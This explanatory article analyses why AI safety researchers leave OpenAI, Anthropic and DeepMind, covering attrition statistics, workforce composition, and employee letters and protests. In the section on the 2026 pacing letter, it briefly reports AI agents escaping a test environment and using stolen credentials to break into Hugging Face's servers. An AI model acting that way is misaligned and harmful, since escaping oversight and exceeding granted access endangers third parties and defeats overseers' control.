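In August, after the first departures in this sequence, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left. Goldman's article, *Exodus at OpenAI*, names ten people who had gone, or 11 including Kokotajlo, so at least three of the roughly 14 are unidentified. Some of the researchers who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo's estimate did not cover other OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of its current models.

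Kokotajlo did not think the people who left were acting together. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He could not speak for all of them, but suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish.

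Kokotajlo's remark is evidence against an organized walkout, but departures can spread without one. Every bank employee in the study by Felps and colleagues could truthfully have said that quitting was a personal decision. A researcher can give up individually and still do so sooner because the two colleagues she most respected have gone. Kokotajlo had also left before most of the others, so he knew about their decisions mainly through friends.

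Campbell's case is more direct evidence that one departure influenced another. Futurism reported that Brundage's exit helped prompt hers, and she wrote in her farewell message that she was unsettled by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. But OpenAI closed her team at the same time, and she might have resigned over that even if Brundage had stayed.

Campbell later testified that about half of her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Closing a team forces all its members to decide whether to stay within the same few weeks, so a burst of departures would be likely even if none of them discussed it. However, when OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, all the members moved to other teams, Platformer reported. Some of them may have left later, and their skills may have been easier to use elsewhere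 in the company than those of Campbell's colleagues.

### Comparing the losses with ordinary attrition

Some of the 14 people would have left anyway, because AI researchers change jobs often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there two years after joining. If people leave at a steady rate, that figure can be used to estimate roughly how many departures to expect in the eight months from January to August 2024.

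If 67% of staff stay for two years and people leave at a steady rate, about 87.5% (the cube root of 0.67) stay for eight months. A group of 30 would therefore be expected to lose about four people in that time. Kokotajlo reported 14 departures, more than three times as many. At that pace, only about 15% of the group would have remained after two years.

If 30 people had each decided independently, with a 12.5% chance of leaving, the probability of losing 14 or more would have been about 1 in 220,000. The calculation has several weaknesses, so it is weaker evidence that something unusual was happening than that figure suggests.

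The count is an informal estimate by one former employee, a critic of the company, who also decided who belonged in the group. A moderate error would not remove the gap, since even ten departures would be more than twice the expected number. A broader definition of safety work might remove it if it added many people who had stayed.

The retention figure is a poor match for this group because it covers recruits in all kinds of jobs during their first two years. Some of the safety staff had been at OpenAI much longer, and Sutskever had helped to found it. People's chance of leaving also changes over time, for example when their shares vest. The background departure rate for experienced safety researchers in 2024 could have been higher or lower than 12.5%.

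People also noticed this group because so many of its members had resigned. Anyone who searches a large company for the team with the worst losses will find one that looks alarming. This alone can't explain odds of 1 in 220,000, but those odds depend on the assumption that people decided independently, which is probably false.

Suppose the 30 researchers were five groups of six close colleagues, and each group stayed or left together, with the same 12.5% chance of leaving. The chance of losing at least 14 people would then be about 1 in 60. A company of 900 employees has room for 30 teams of this size, and the chance that at least one of them lost that many would be nearly 40%. Real colleagues' decisions are less closely linked than this, so the true odds lie somewhere between these extremes.

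Several of the safety staff described the same grievances, and OpenAI closed the team that many of them belonged to, so they probably left faster than usual. But the calculation can't show why. The 14 departures could have happened because everyone had separately become more willing to leave, or because a few resignations had set off the others.

### Telling contagion from a shared cause

OpenAI's safety researchers may have left around the same time because they shared the same circumstances, rather than because they influenced each other. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without imitating each other. The researchers had all seen Altman return and the board change, and many had been short of computing power. Employees had also been waiting for a share sale that went ahead after the crisis, so some may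 have postponed leaving until they had the money.

When resignations share a cause, an outsider can easily think that one led to another. According to Business Insider, Krueger resigned a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and she made the decision independently. But she announced her resignation in the week after they announced theirs and said that she shared their concerns, so anyone going by the announcement dates could easily conclude that she had followed them.

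A company can also choose to announce several departures at once. When Murati and the two research leaders left in September 2024, Altman said that they had decided "independently of each other and amicably", The Hill reported. He said the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce all three departures at once and hand over to new leaders together. Altman had an obvious interest in making the departures look routine, but companies do often combine such changes.

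A company can cause a cluster of departures by pushing people out. In one week of August 2026 OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer, its chief futurist and its heads of ethics and safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). *Axios* also reported the view that the departures were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Around the same time OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which worked on dangers such as biological and cyber threats. It described staff cuts as part of "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. When a reorganization removes sales and safety executives in the same week, their departures are more likely to share a cause than to have spread among people worried about AI risk.

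Another difficulty is that people choose colleagues and friends who resemble them. Two researchers who met through a shared worry about AI may both resign because of that worry, and their friendship will make it look as if one persuaded the other. In 2009, Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied how a mobile service spread among 27 million users of an instant-messaging network, and found that similarity between friends explained more than half of what had looked like contagion. Safety researchers at one company are probably even more alike than friends on a messaging network.

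OpenAI could use its own records to help determine whether some departures led to others. It would need to know when people decided to leave or began looking for jobs, since they may have announced their departures in a different order. It could then compare researchers who did the same work and had the same job prospects elsewhere but were close to different people. If departures strongly influenced other departures, researchers whose closest collaborators had resigned should have left sooner than the others. If people left because a team closed or chips were scarce, those equally affected should have left at similar rates, whoever their friends were.

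Departures unrelated to the company would provide an even better test. If a researcher leaves because her husband has found work abroad, her resignation is not evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety. If more of her close colleagues then left, that would suggest that losing a colleague is enough to unsettle people. If departures rose only after someone had resigned in protest, colleagues were more likely responding to the reasons for the protest.

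The economists Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining studied small German firms that had lost a worker to an unexpected death. They found that the remaining employees' wages rose and that they became more likely to stay, apparently because the firms needed them more. But a safety researcher's resignation, unlike a death, is most likely to suggest to colleagues that there are better jobs elsewhere and that someone well informed has lost faith in the management.

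## Where departing staff go and what that changes

In February 2019, seven people at OpenAI signed a paper on the policy implications of GPT-2. By October 2024, only Alec Radford still worked there, according to Obsolete. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had helped found one competitor, Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever had started another, Safe Superintelligence. Jeffrey Wu had resigned, and Miles Brundage was leaving to do independent policy work.

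A departure can affect more than the team that loses a member. A researcher who joins a competitor makes it stronger, while one who joins an outside evaluator may help check on several companies at once. The departing researcher's replacement may also care less about safety.

### Departures that created rivals

Accounts differ on why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) wrote that they were reportedly worried about OpenAI rapidly scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. *Obsolete* repeated a report that they had first tried to push Sam Altman out over safety, which Anthropic disputes. Dario Amodei gave a milder explanation on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, saying that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

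If the disputed report is right, Anthropic's founders tried to change OpenAI's leadership, failed and left. In Amodei's version, they left because they saw little point in a long argument. Either way, OpenAI lost several senior people who wanted a different approach, and they were gone when its board and chief executive fell out three years later.

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy. The company planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, to avoid short-term commercial pressure. It still had to raise money and compete for staff. OpenAI reportedly offered researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence. Meta hired Gross away in 2025.

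Many founders leave for reasons that have little to do with safety, so a count of new companies can't show how many departures were over safety. Nolan reported that Mira Murati recruited about 20 people from OpenAI for her start-up before she announced it in February 2025. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which investors soon valued at $5.1 billion. In August 2026, Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop.

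Safety researchers at OpenAI could also move to Anthropic, another company with frontier models, as Jan Leike did in 2024. Hirschman thought an easy exit like this could weaken voice, meaning people's efforts to change an organization from within.

The new company also added to the competition that had worried its founders. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until the summer of 2026, argued that the company had sped up the race considerably by advancing the frontier itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He also credited it with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research and making the risks better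 known. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without this rival, so the overall effect is uncertain.

### Which companies keep their staff

Two firms have published data on where AI staff go. SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many recruits were still at a company two years after joining. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's results, including how many people each company hired for every one who left.

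| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

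Both methods have gaps. People may update their LinkedIn profiles late or give incomplete dates, and SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company because Meta's AI group has no separate profile. Zeki excluded managers, executives and nontechnical staff, and it may have missed some researchers because it relied on public information. Some DeepMind contracts reportedly bar researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, so a few of its losses may appear late.

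DeepMind does well on SignalFire's measure and badly on Zeki's. Both could be accurate, because SignalFire studied 2023 and 2024 and looked only at employees' first two years. Zeki's ratio includes veterans and fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A lower ratio can mean more departures, fewer hires, or both.

Checking how many of a paper's authors still work at a company is a cruder method, but it captures people who had been there for years. *Obsolete* looked at four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage co-wrote, and found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in October 2024, a loss of 83% in four or five years. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, had left by August 2026, a loss of 45% in about five years. Brundage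 worked on policy, so his co-authors were probably more likely than most OpenAI staff to care about how the company was run.

### Why a job move is a poor vote on safety

A fast-growing company would have a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff were no happier than anyone else's, so these figures alone don't show that AI researchers prefer the company that takes safety most seriously. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100, or 10%. The first grows to 1,200, so it must hire 300 people, three for every departure. The second grows to 2,500, so it must hire 1,600, or 16 for every departure.

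Zeki's figures can be adjusted for growth. A company's growth equals its arrivals minus its departures, so dividing its growth rate by one less than its ratio of arrivals to departures gives its departures as a share of its starting staff. If Anthropic grew by 152% in 2025, its departures equalled about 7% of its staff at the start of the year. If OpenAI grew by 97%, its departures equalled about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are probably averages over several years, but they suggest that Anthropic did keep its staff better than OpenAI.

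Fast growth also means that many employees are new. When a company's headcount grows 152% a year, about 60% of its staff have joined within the past year. Most of them have had little time to grow tired of the job, and many are still waiting for their first shares.

Company size can distort the ratio of staff moves between two employers. If one company has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each group moves to the other company, 40 people go in one direction and 10 in the other. The ratio is 4 to 1 even though both groups were equally likely to switch. SignalFire described its ratios as differences in likelihood but did not explain whether it had adjusted for size. It noted, however, that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff made some of the movement predictable.

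Retention also depends on the mix of jobs. In its report on large technology companies, SignalFire (2026) put attrition at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff. An AI company's overall retention could therefore fall if it hires a big sales force, even if its researchers feel the same about safety.

People also move for money, status and interesting work. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked DeepMind's turn toward products. Nolan did not report that any of the five mentioned safety, and someone frustrated by Google's position in the race may want to go faster. More of the people who left DeepMind went to Meta and OpenAI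 combined than to Anthropic.

A person can also regret a move. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives". Data on job moves would show that Anthropic gained and then lost him, but not that he had come to object to both companies.

Anthropic's reputation for safety has probably attracted some people, and Leike's public criticism of OpenAI before he moved is good evidence that it attracted him. For the others, a better test would be whether safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic at a higher rate than engineers with similar pay and experience. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki has published that comparison.

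### How a workforce becomes more alike

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organization's character comes mostly from the kind of people in it. According to his attraction-selection-attrition theory, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations hire applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time the staff become more alike. Schneider thought this could be dangerous, because an organization full of similar people may adapt badly when its circumstances change.

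A leadership conflict could affect who applies to a company, who is hired and who leaves. When one side wins in public, applicants learn what kind of company they would be joining. Managers on the winning side choose whom to hire, and some employees on the losing side leave.

Early evidence for the theory was mixed. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, tested the first part on students who were about to graduate. They measured 14 personality traits, then showed the students videos of job interviews at two invented companies, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded everyone for the company's results. The students received an offer from each and had to choose. Those who chose different companies differed in only one of the traits, the need for achievement. However, no real job was at stake, and the students had only a short video to judge from.

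A decade later, Schneider and three colleagues tested the outcome of the whole process using personality data on about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. Managers at the same organization were more alike in personality than managers in general. That fits the theory, but people may also grow more alike after they join. Neither study measured attitudes to safety.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are safety-minded, meaning they would accept a delay to deal with a risk. After a leadership conflict, 40% of them and 15% of the other 900 leave within a year, so 60 safety-minded employees and 765 others remain. The company then grows to 2,000 by hiring 1,175 people, of whom 5%, or about 59, are safety-minded. It now has about 119 safety-minded employees, and their share has fallen from 10% to 5.9%.

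Most of the fall in the safety-minded staff's share would have happened even if the conflict had driven none of them out. If they had left at the same 15% rate as everyone else, their share would still have dropped to 7.1%. The table assumes that the company replaces the people who leave but does not grow.

| | Company grows to 2,000 | Company stays at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of safety-minded staff leave | 5.9% | 6.9% |
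| 15% of safety-minded staff leave | 7.1% | 9.3% |

Growth has this effect only because the recruits differ from the existing staff. If 10% of recruits were safety-minded and everyone left at the same rate, the share of safety-minded staff would stay at 10% however fast the company grew. With the same recruits and the heavy departures, it would fall only to 8.9%. In this example, a company that wanted to keep its original outlook would gain more from changing whom it hired than from persuading its critics to stay.

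The balance depends on how quickly the company is growing. The example roughly matches OpenAI's growth in technical staff. At DeepMind's 27% growth, the safety-minded share would fall to 8.3% with equal departure rates and to 6.5% with the heavy departure rates, so the extra departures would account for slightly more than half of the fall. Repeated losses add up, so a second year exactly like the first would reduce the fast-growing company's safety-minded share to about 4.7%, lower than the share among its recruits.

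In the fast-growing company, the number of safety-minded people rises from 100 to 119, although their share of the staff falls. A larger group could test more models or write more safety research. But it would have a harder time winning an argument across the company, and fewer than 6% of staff would have signed a letter even if every member of the group did. The count also leaves out seniority. Losing a chief scientist who can argue for more computing power may matter more than gaining several junior researchers.

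OpenAI had about 770 employees when its board dismissed Altman and about 1,700 a year later, *Obsolete* reported. Even if nobody had left, employees who were there during the crisis would have made up only about 45% of the staff. Nobody has published how many of the newcomers were safety-minded, and some may have cared more about safety than the people they replaced.

The kinds of jobs at these companies are changing as well. SignalFire's 2026 report found that six leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, were coming to resemble large technology companies, with about one in six staff working in recruiting and human resources, finance or legal. People in these jobs may care as much about AI risk as researchers do, but they are less likely to know when a test of a model has been skipped.

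Schneider's theory also applies to the companies that safety-minded people join. If OpenAI's most cautious researchers move to Anthropic, both workforces may become more uniform. Zarkesh described something like this at Anthropic, which he thinks selects for altruistic people. He wrote that biases are especially hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who share them, and that he did not see the extent of his own until he left.

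### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In the fall of 2026 several people asked AI company employees to reconsider their jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in September that departing staff were asking former colleagues whether they wanted to keep working on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The most prominent appeal came in October from Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work.

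Bengio argues partly from his own experience. For years he played down warnings about AI because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm. He does not judge people who stay at the companies, but he asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to take part in work that may endanger humanity. He thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that a responsible company, or the United States, must build the most powerful AI first. In his view, no company or country is ready to build it safely, so it would not help if the best of them built it first.

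Bengio offered an alternative, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He told readers that LawZero and groups like it needed more people, so he was recruiting as well as giving moral advice. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it may have made him optimistic about how much people could achieve outside the companies.

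Bengio accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. That advantage is the best reason to stay, since some safety work is possible only at a company that has the models and the customers. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, the achievements he described included developing and deploying defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*. An outside researcher could have invented such defenses but could not have installed them in Anthropic's products.

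When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that regulation settles few of the decisions frontier companies make, so their employees settle most of them. If every safety-minded employee in the worked example had followed Bengio's advice and left, about 3% of the company's staff would have been safety-minded at the end of the year, all of them new recruits. A public appeal to leave might also discourage such people from applying, lowering the share further. Obsolete pointed out that this would matter little if the company's leaders were never going to change their minds. But employees usually have to judge that without knowing what executives say in private.

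Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, said his former colleagues feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Concern about who would replace them is a weaker reason to stay for people with rare skills, because an employer may need months to replace a leading engineer and the work may slow in the meantime. That concern is a stronger reason for a safety researcher, whose employer could fill the job with someone less determined or not fill it at all.

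Benton went to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He thought governments would be unlikely to restrain AI development while they could not see it, and hoped independent checks would change companies' incentives. Joining an evaluator is a way to leave a company without giving up all access to the models. However, evaluators usually depend on companies for that access, so they benefit from having sympathetic people inside.

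Zarkesh argued that his former colleagues' reason for staying at Anthropic could distort their judgment, though he did not ask them to resign. In his account, people who believe Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that would slow it down. They also have a reason to keep distrusting OpenAI, because Anthropic would have less need to race if OpenAI were equally responsible. He thought this helped explain how Anthropic, once unsure whether to do research on AI capabilities, came to favor pushing toward AI that improves itself.

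This argument faced a small test within days. Zarkesh had praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a step toward an agreement on the pace of AI development. He worried that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to almost any such plan, and that even its own staff might struggle to tell those objections from self-interest. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, which was more cooperative than Zarkesh had feared. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Those objections may well be correct, and Zarkesh had made a similar one himself, so they do not show that Anthropic was protecting its position.

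Zarkesh, like Bengio and Benton, may be justifying his own choice, since people who gave up a lot for a decision tend to look for reasons to think it was right, whether they left or stayed. Zarkesh formed much of his current view during three months of conversations with people outside Anthropic, who have their own biases. He also credited Anthropic with sacrifices that fit the case for staying, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. It is unclear how much its employees influenced those decisions.

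The argument for leaving is most convincing for an engineer who makes models more powerful and has little say over how the company uses them. It is less convincing for a researcher who can stop a release or deploy a defense, if she can point to decisions that would have gone differently without her. Bengio does not distinguish between these cases in his appeal, and he asks people to decide individually. OpenAI's staff, however, got their way in November 2023 by threatening to leave together, and hardly any of them had to go.

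## Objecting from inside

Most employees who disagree with their leaders about safety don't resign or threaten to. They can raise the matter with a manager, sign a letter, criticize the company publicly while still working there, or keep quiet. Staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all of these since 2018. Some of their efforts changed company policy for years, while others got no answer.

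### Why people speak up or keep quiet

In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published a study based on interviews with 40 employees, 34 of whom had at some point felt unable to tell their boss about a problem they thought important. A quarter of the 40 thought speaking up would have been pointless, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The most common worry was that others would see them as complainers or troublemakers.

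Fear and a sense of futility seem to have different effects. Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan pooled earlier studies in 2021 and found that how often employees spoke up depended more on whether they thought they could influence anything than on whether they felt safe. The reverse was true of how often they held something back. A company could therefore promise never to punish its critics and still hear little from them if they expect nothing to change.

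In a study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain, published in 2007, James Detert and Ethan Burris found that employees suggested more improvements when their manager seemed open to ideas, apparently because they felt safer. The link held after the researchers accounted for personality and job satisfaction, and it was strongest among the best performers. Managers may also become more open to people who make good suggestions, so openness is probably not the whole explanation. But if AI researchers behave similarly, a leader who brushes off objections could silence the people whose judgment the company most needs.

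Danielle King, Ann Marie Ryan and Linn Van Dyne found in 2019 that people whose suggestion a manager had turned down were more willing to speak up again if the manager explained the decision considerately. A researcher who asks for a later launch date is challenging how things are done, and Burris reported in 2012 that managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who did this than to those who spoke in support of existing practice.

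### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018. About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the parent company's workforce, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

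On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Within a week Pichai published the AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

The signers got less than they had asked for. Google did not cancel the contract early, and its principles still allowed other military work. The protest was a substantial result for a letter, but it changed Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's, because other companies took over the Maven work. Google's promise about weapons lasted six years and eight months, until the company removed it in February 2025.

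By then, Google had already become less willing to concede to employees' objections. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In August *Time* reported that they had received no meaningful response.

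The Maven contract was reportedly worth only $9 million at first, although executives hoped for much more later. Google could afford to give it up to keep its researchers happy. By 2025 military work was a far larger market, and Google's main competitors were pursuing it.

### The "Right to Warn"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all the signers who still worked at OpenAI.

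The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and outside bodies, and to support open criticism. It also asked them to protect people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Neither was a concession to the signers. OpenAI had announced the committee a week before the letter, the news site VentureBeat reported, and many of its members were OpenAI directors. The hotline fell short of the signers' request for a channel that reached regulators and independent experts.

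In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns. The signers had also brought the issue to lawmakers, who later passed some protection for AI whistleblowers. One signer, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September about what the companies were building (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). The request for a culture of open criticism is harder to assess, and OpenAI's staff were arguing about it again two years later.

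### Letters over military use in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same terms. The signers hoped to stop the government from playing the companies off against each other.

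OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that week, and Altman said it contained similar limits. After criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance within days. Outsiders have seen only parts of the contract, so they cannot tell how much the new wording restricts or whether it will last.

In April more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, according to press reports, so the letter seems to have changed nothing.

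Employees may have had more effect at Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the company's researchers had complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But Anthropic's leaders had set the disputed limits themselves, so the researchers were holding them to a position they already had.

### Asking for a way to slow down

The largest letter of 2026 was about the speed of AI development. It came soon after OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts.

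*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later more than 1,300. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz relayed an early count of the share of staff who had signed at each company, which used LinkedIn for the total number of employees:

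| Company | Signers on July 28 | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small compared with the 97% of OpenAI staff who signed the letter of November 2023, but the more recent letter had unusually senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed it, so employees who signed were agreeing with their leadership, which took much less courage than signing the Maven letter.

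The letter's mild wording also made it easy to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems when many signers meant human extinction. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer people and companies. But the ambiguity also makes it unclear how many of the 1,300 signers would support an actual slowdown.

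Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, partly in response to such concerns. The break-in would have been a reason to pause even without the letter. The caution did not stop new work for long. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, one month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

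### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media on September 8, 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

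Coxon suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He argued that a private company should not be deciding on its own to begin the final stretch toward superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI seven months earlier over a similar prediction. Coxon also thought that Anthropic's staff sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

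Coxon said he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares makes it harder to argue that he was promoting the company by exaggerating its power, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His short stay, in a job that involved training models, limits what he could have learned about Anthropic's safety work.

The replies from people who stayed were more unusual than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

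Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, replied in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan reported that Marks said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

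Coxon, Hubinger and Marks largely agreed about the danger, so believing that AI could be catastrophic does not determine whether someone resigns. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* traced the difference to their views on the argument that a careful company must stay in the race because a less careful one would otherwise lead it. Coxon no longer thought that was a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger apparently did.

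Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation statement in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's earlier in 2026. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) attributes the post's reach to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. They probably helped, but the *Wall Street Journal* had also published an interview with Coxon minutes before he posted, and the Hugging Face attack was recent news. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that others had given much the same warning before.

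paddo also relays Mowshowitz's description of the replies as a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a view they had hidden once others do. The timing fits Kuran's theory of preference falsification, but the view was not much of a secret. Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI going very badly at 25% in 2025, and hundreds of his employees had signed the July letter.

On September 13 Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Amodei had written in an essay published the day before that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A few hours later, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had changed nothing, but Shaya Zarkesh later credited Anthropic with delaying its next large training run. Nobody has shown that Coxon influenced the delay.

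### Company policy and political money

Researchers have also pressed OpenAI over its politics. Curi reported that some had publicly criticized a political group that promotes the AI industry's interests before OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to give it another $25 million. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a California bill on independent audits.

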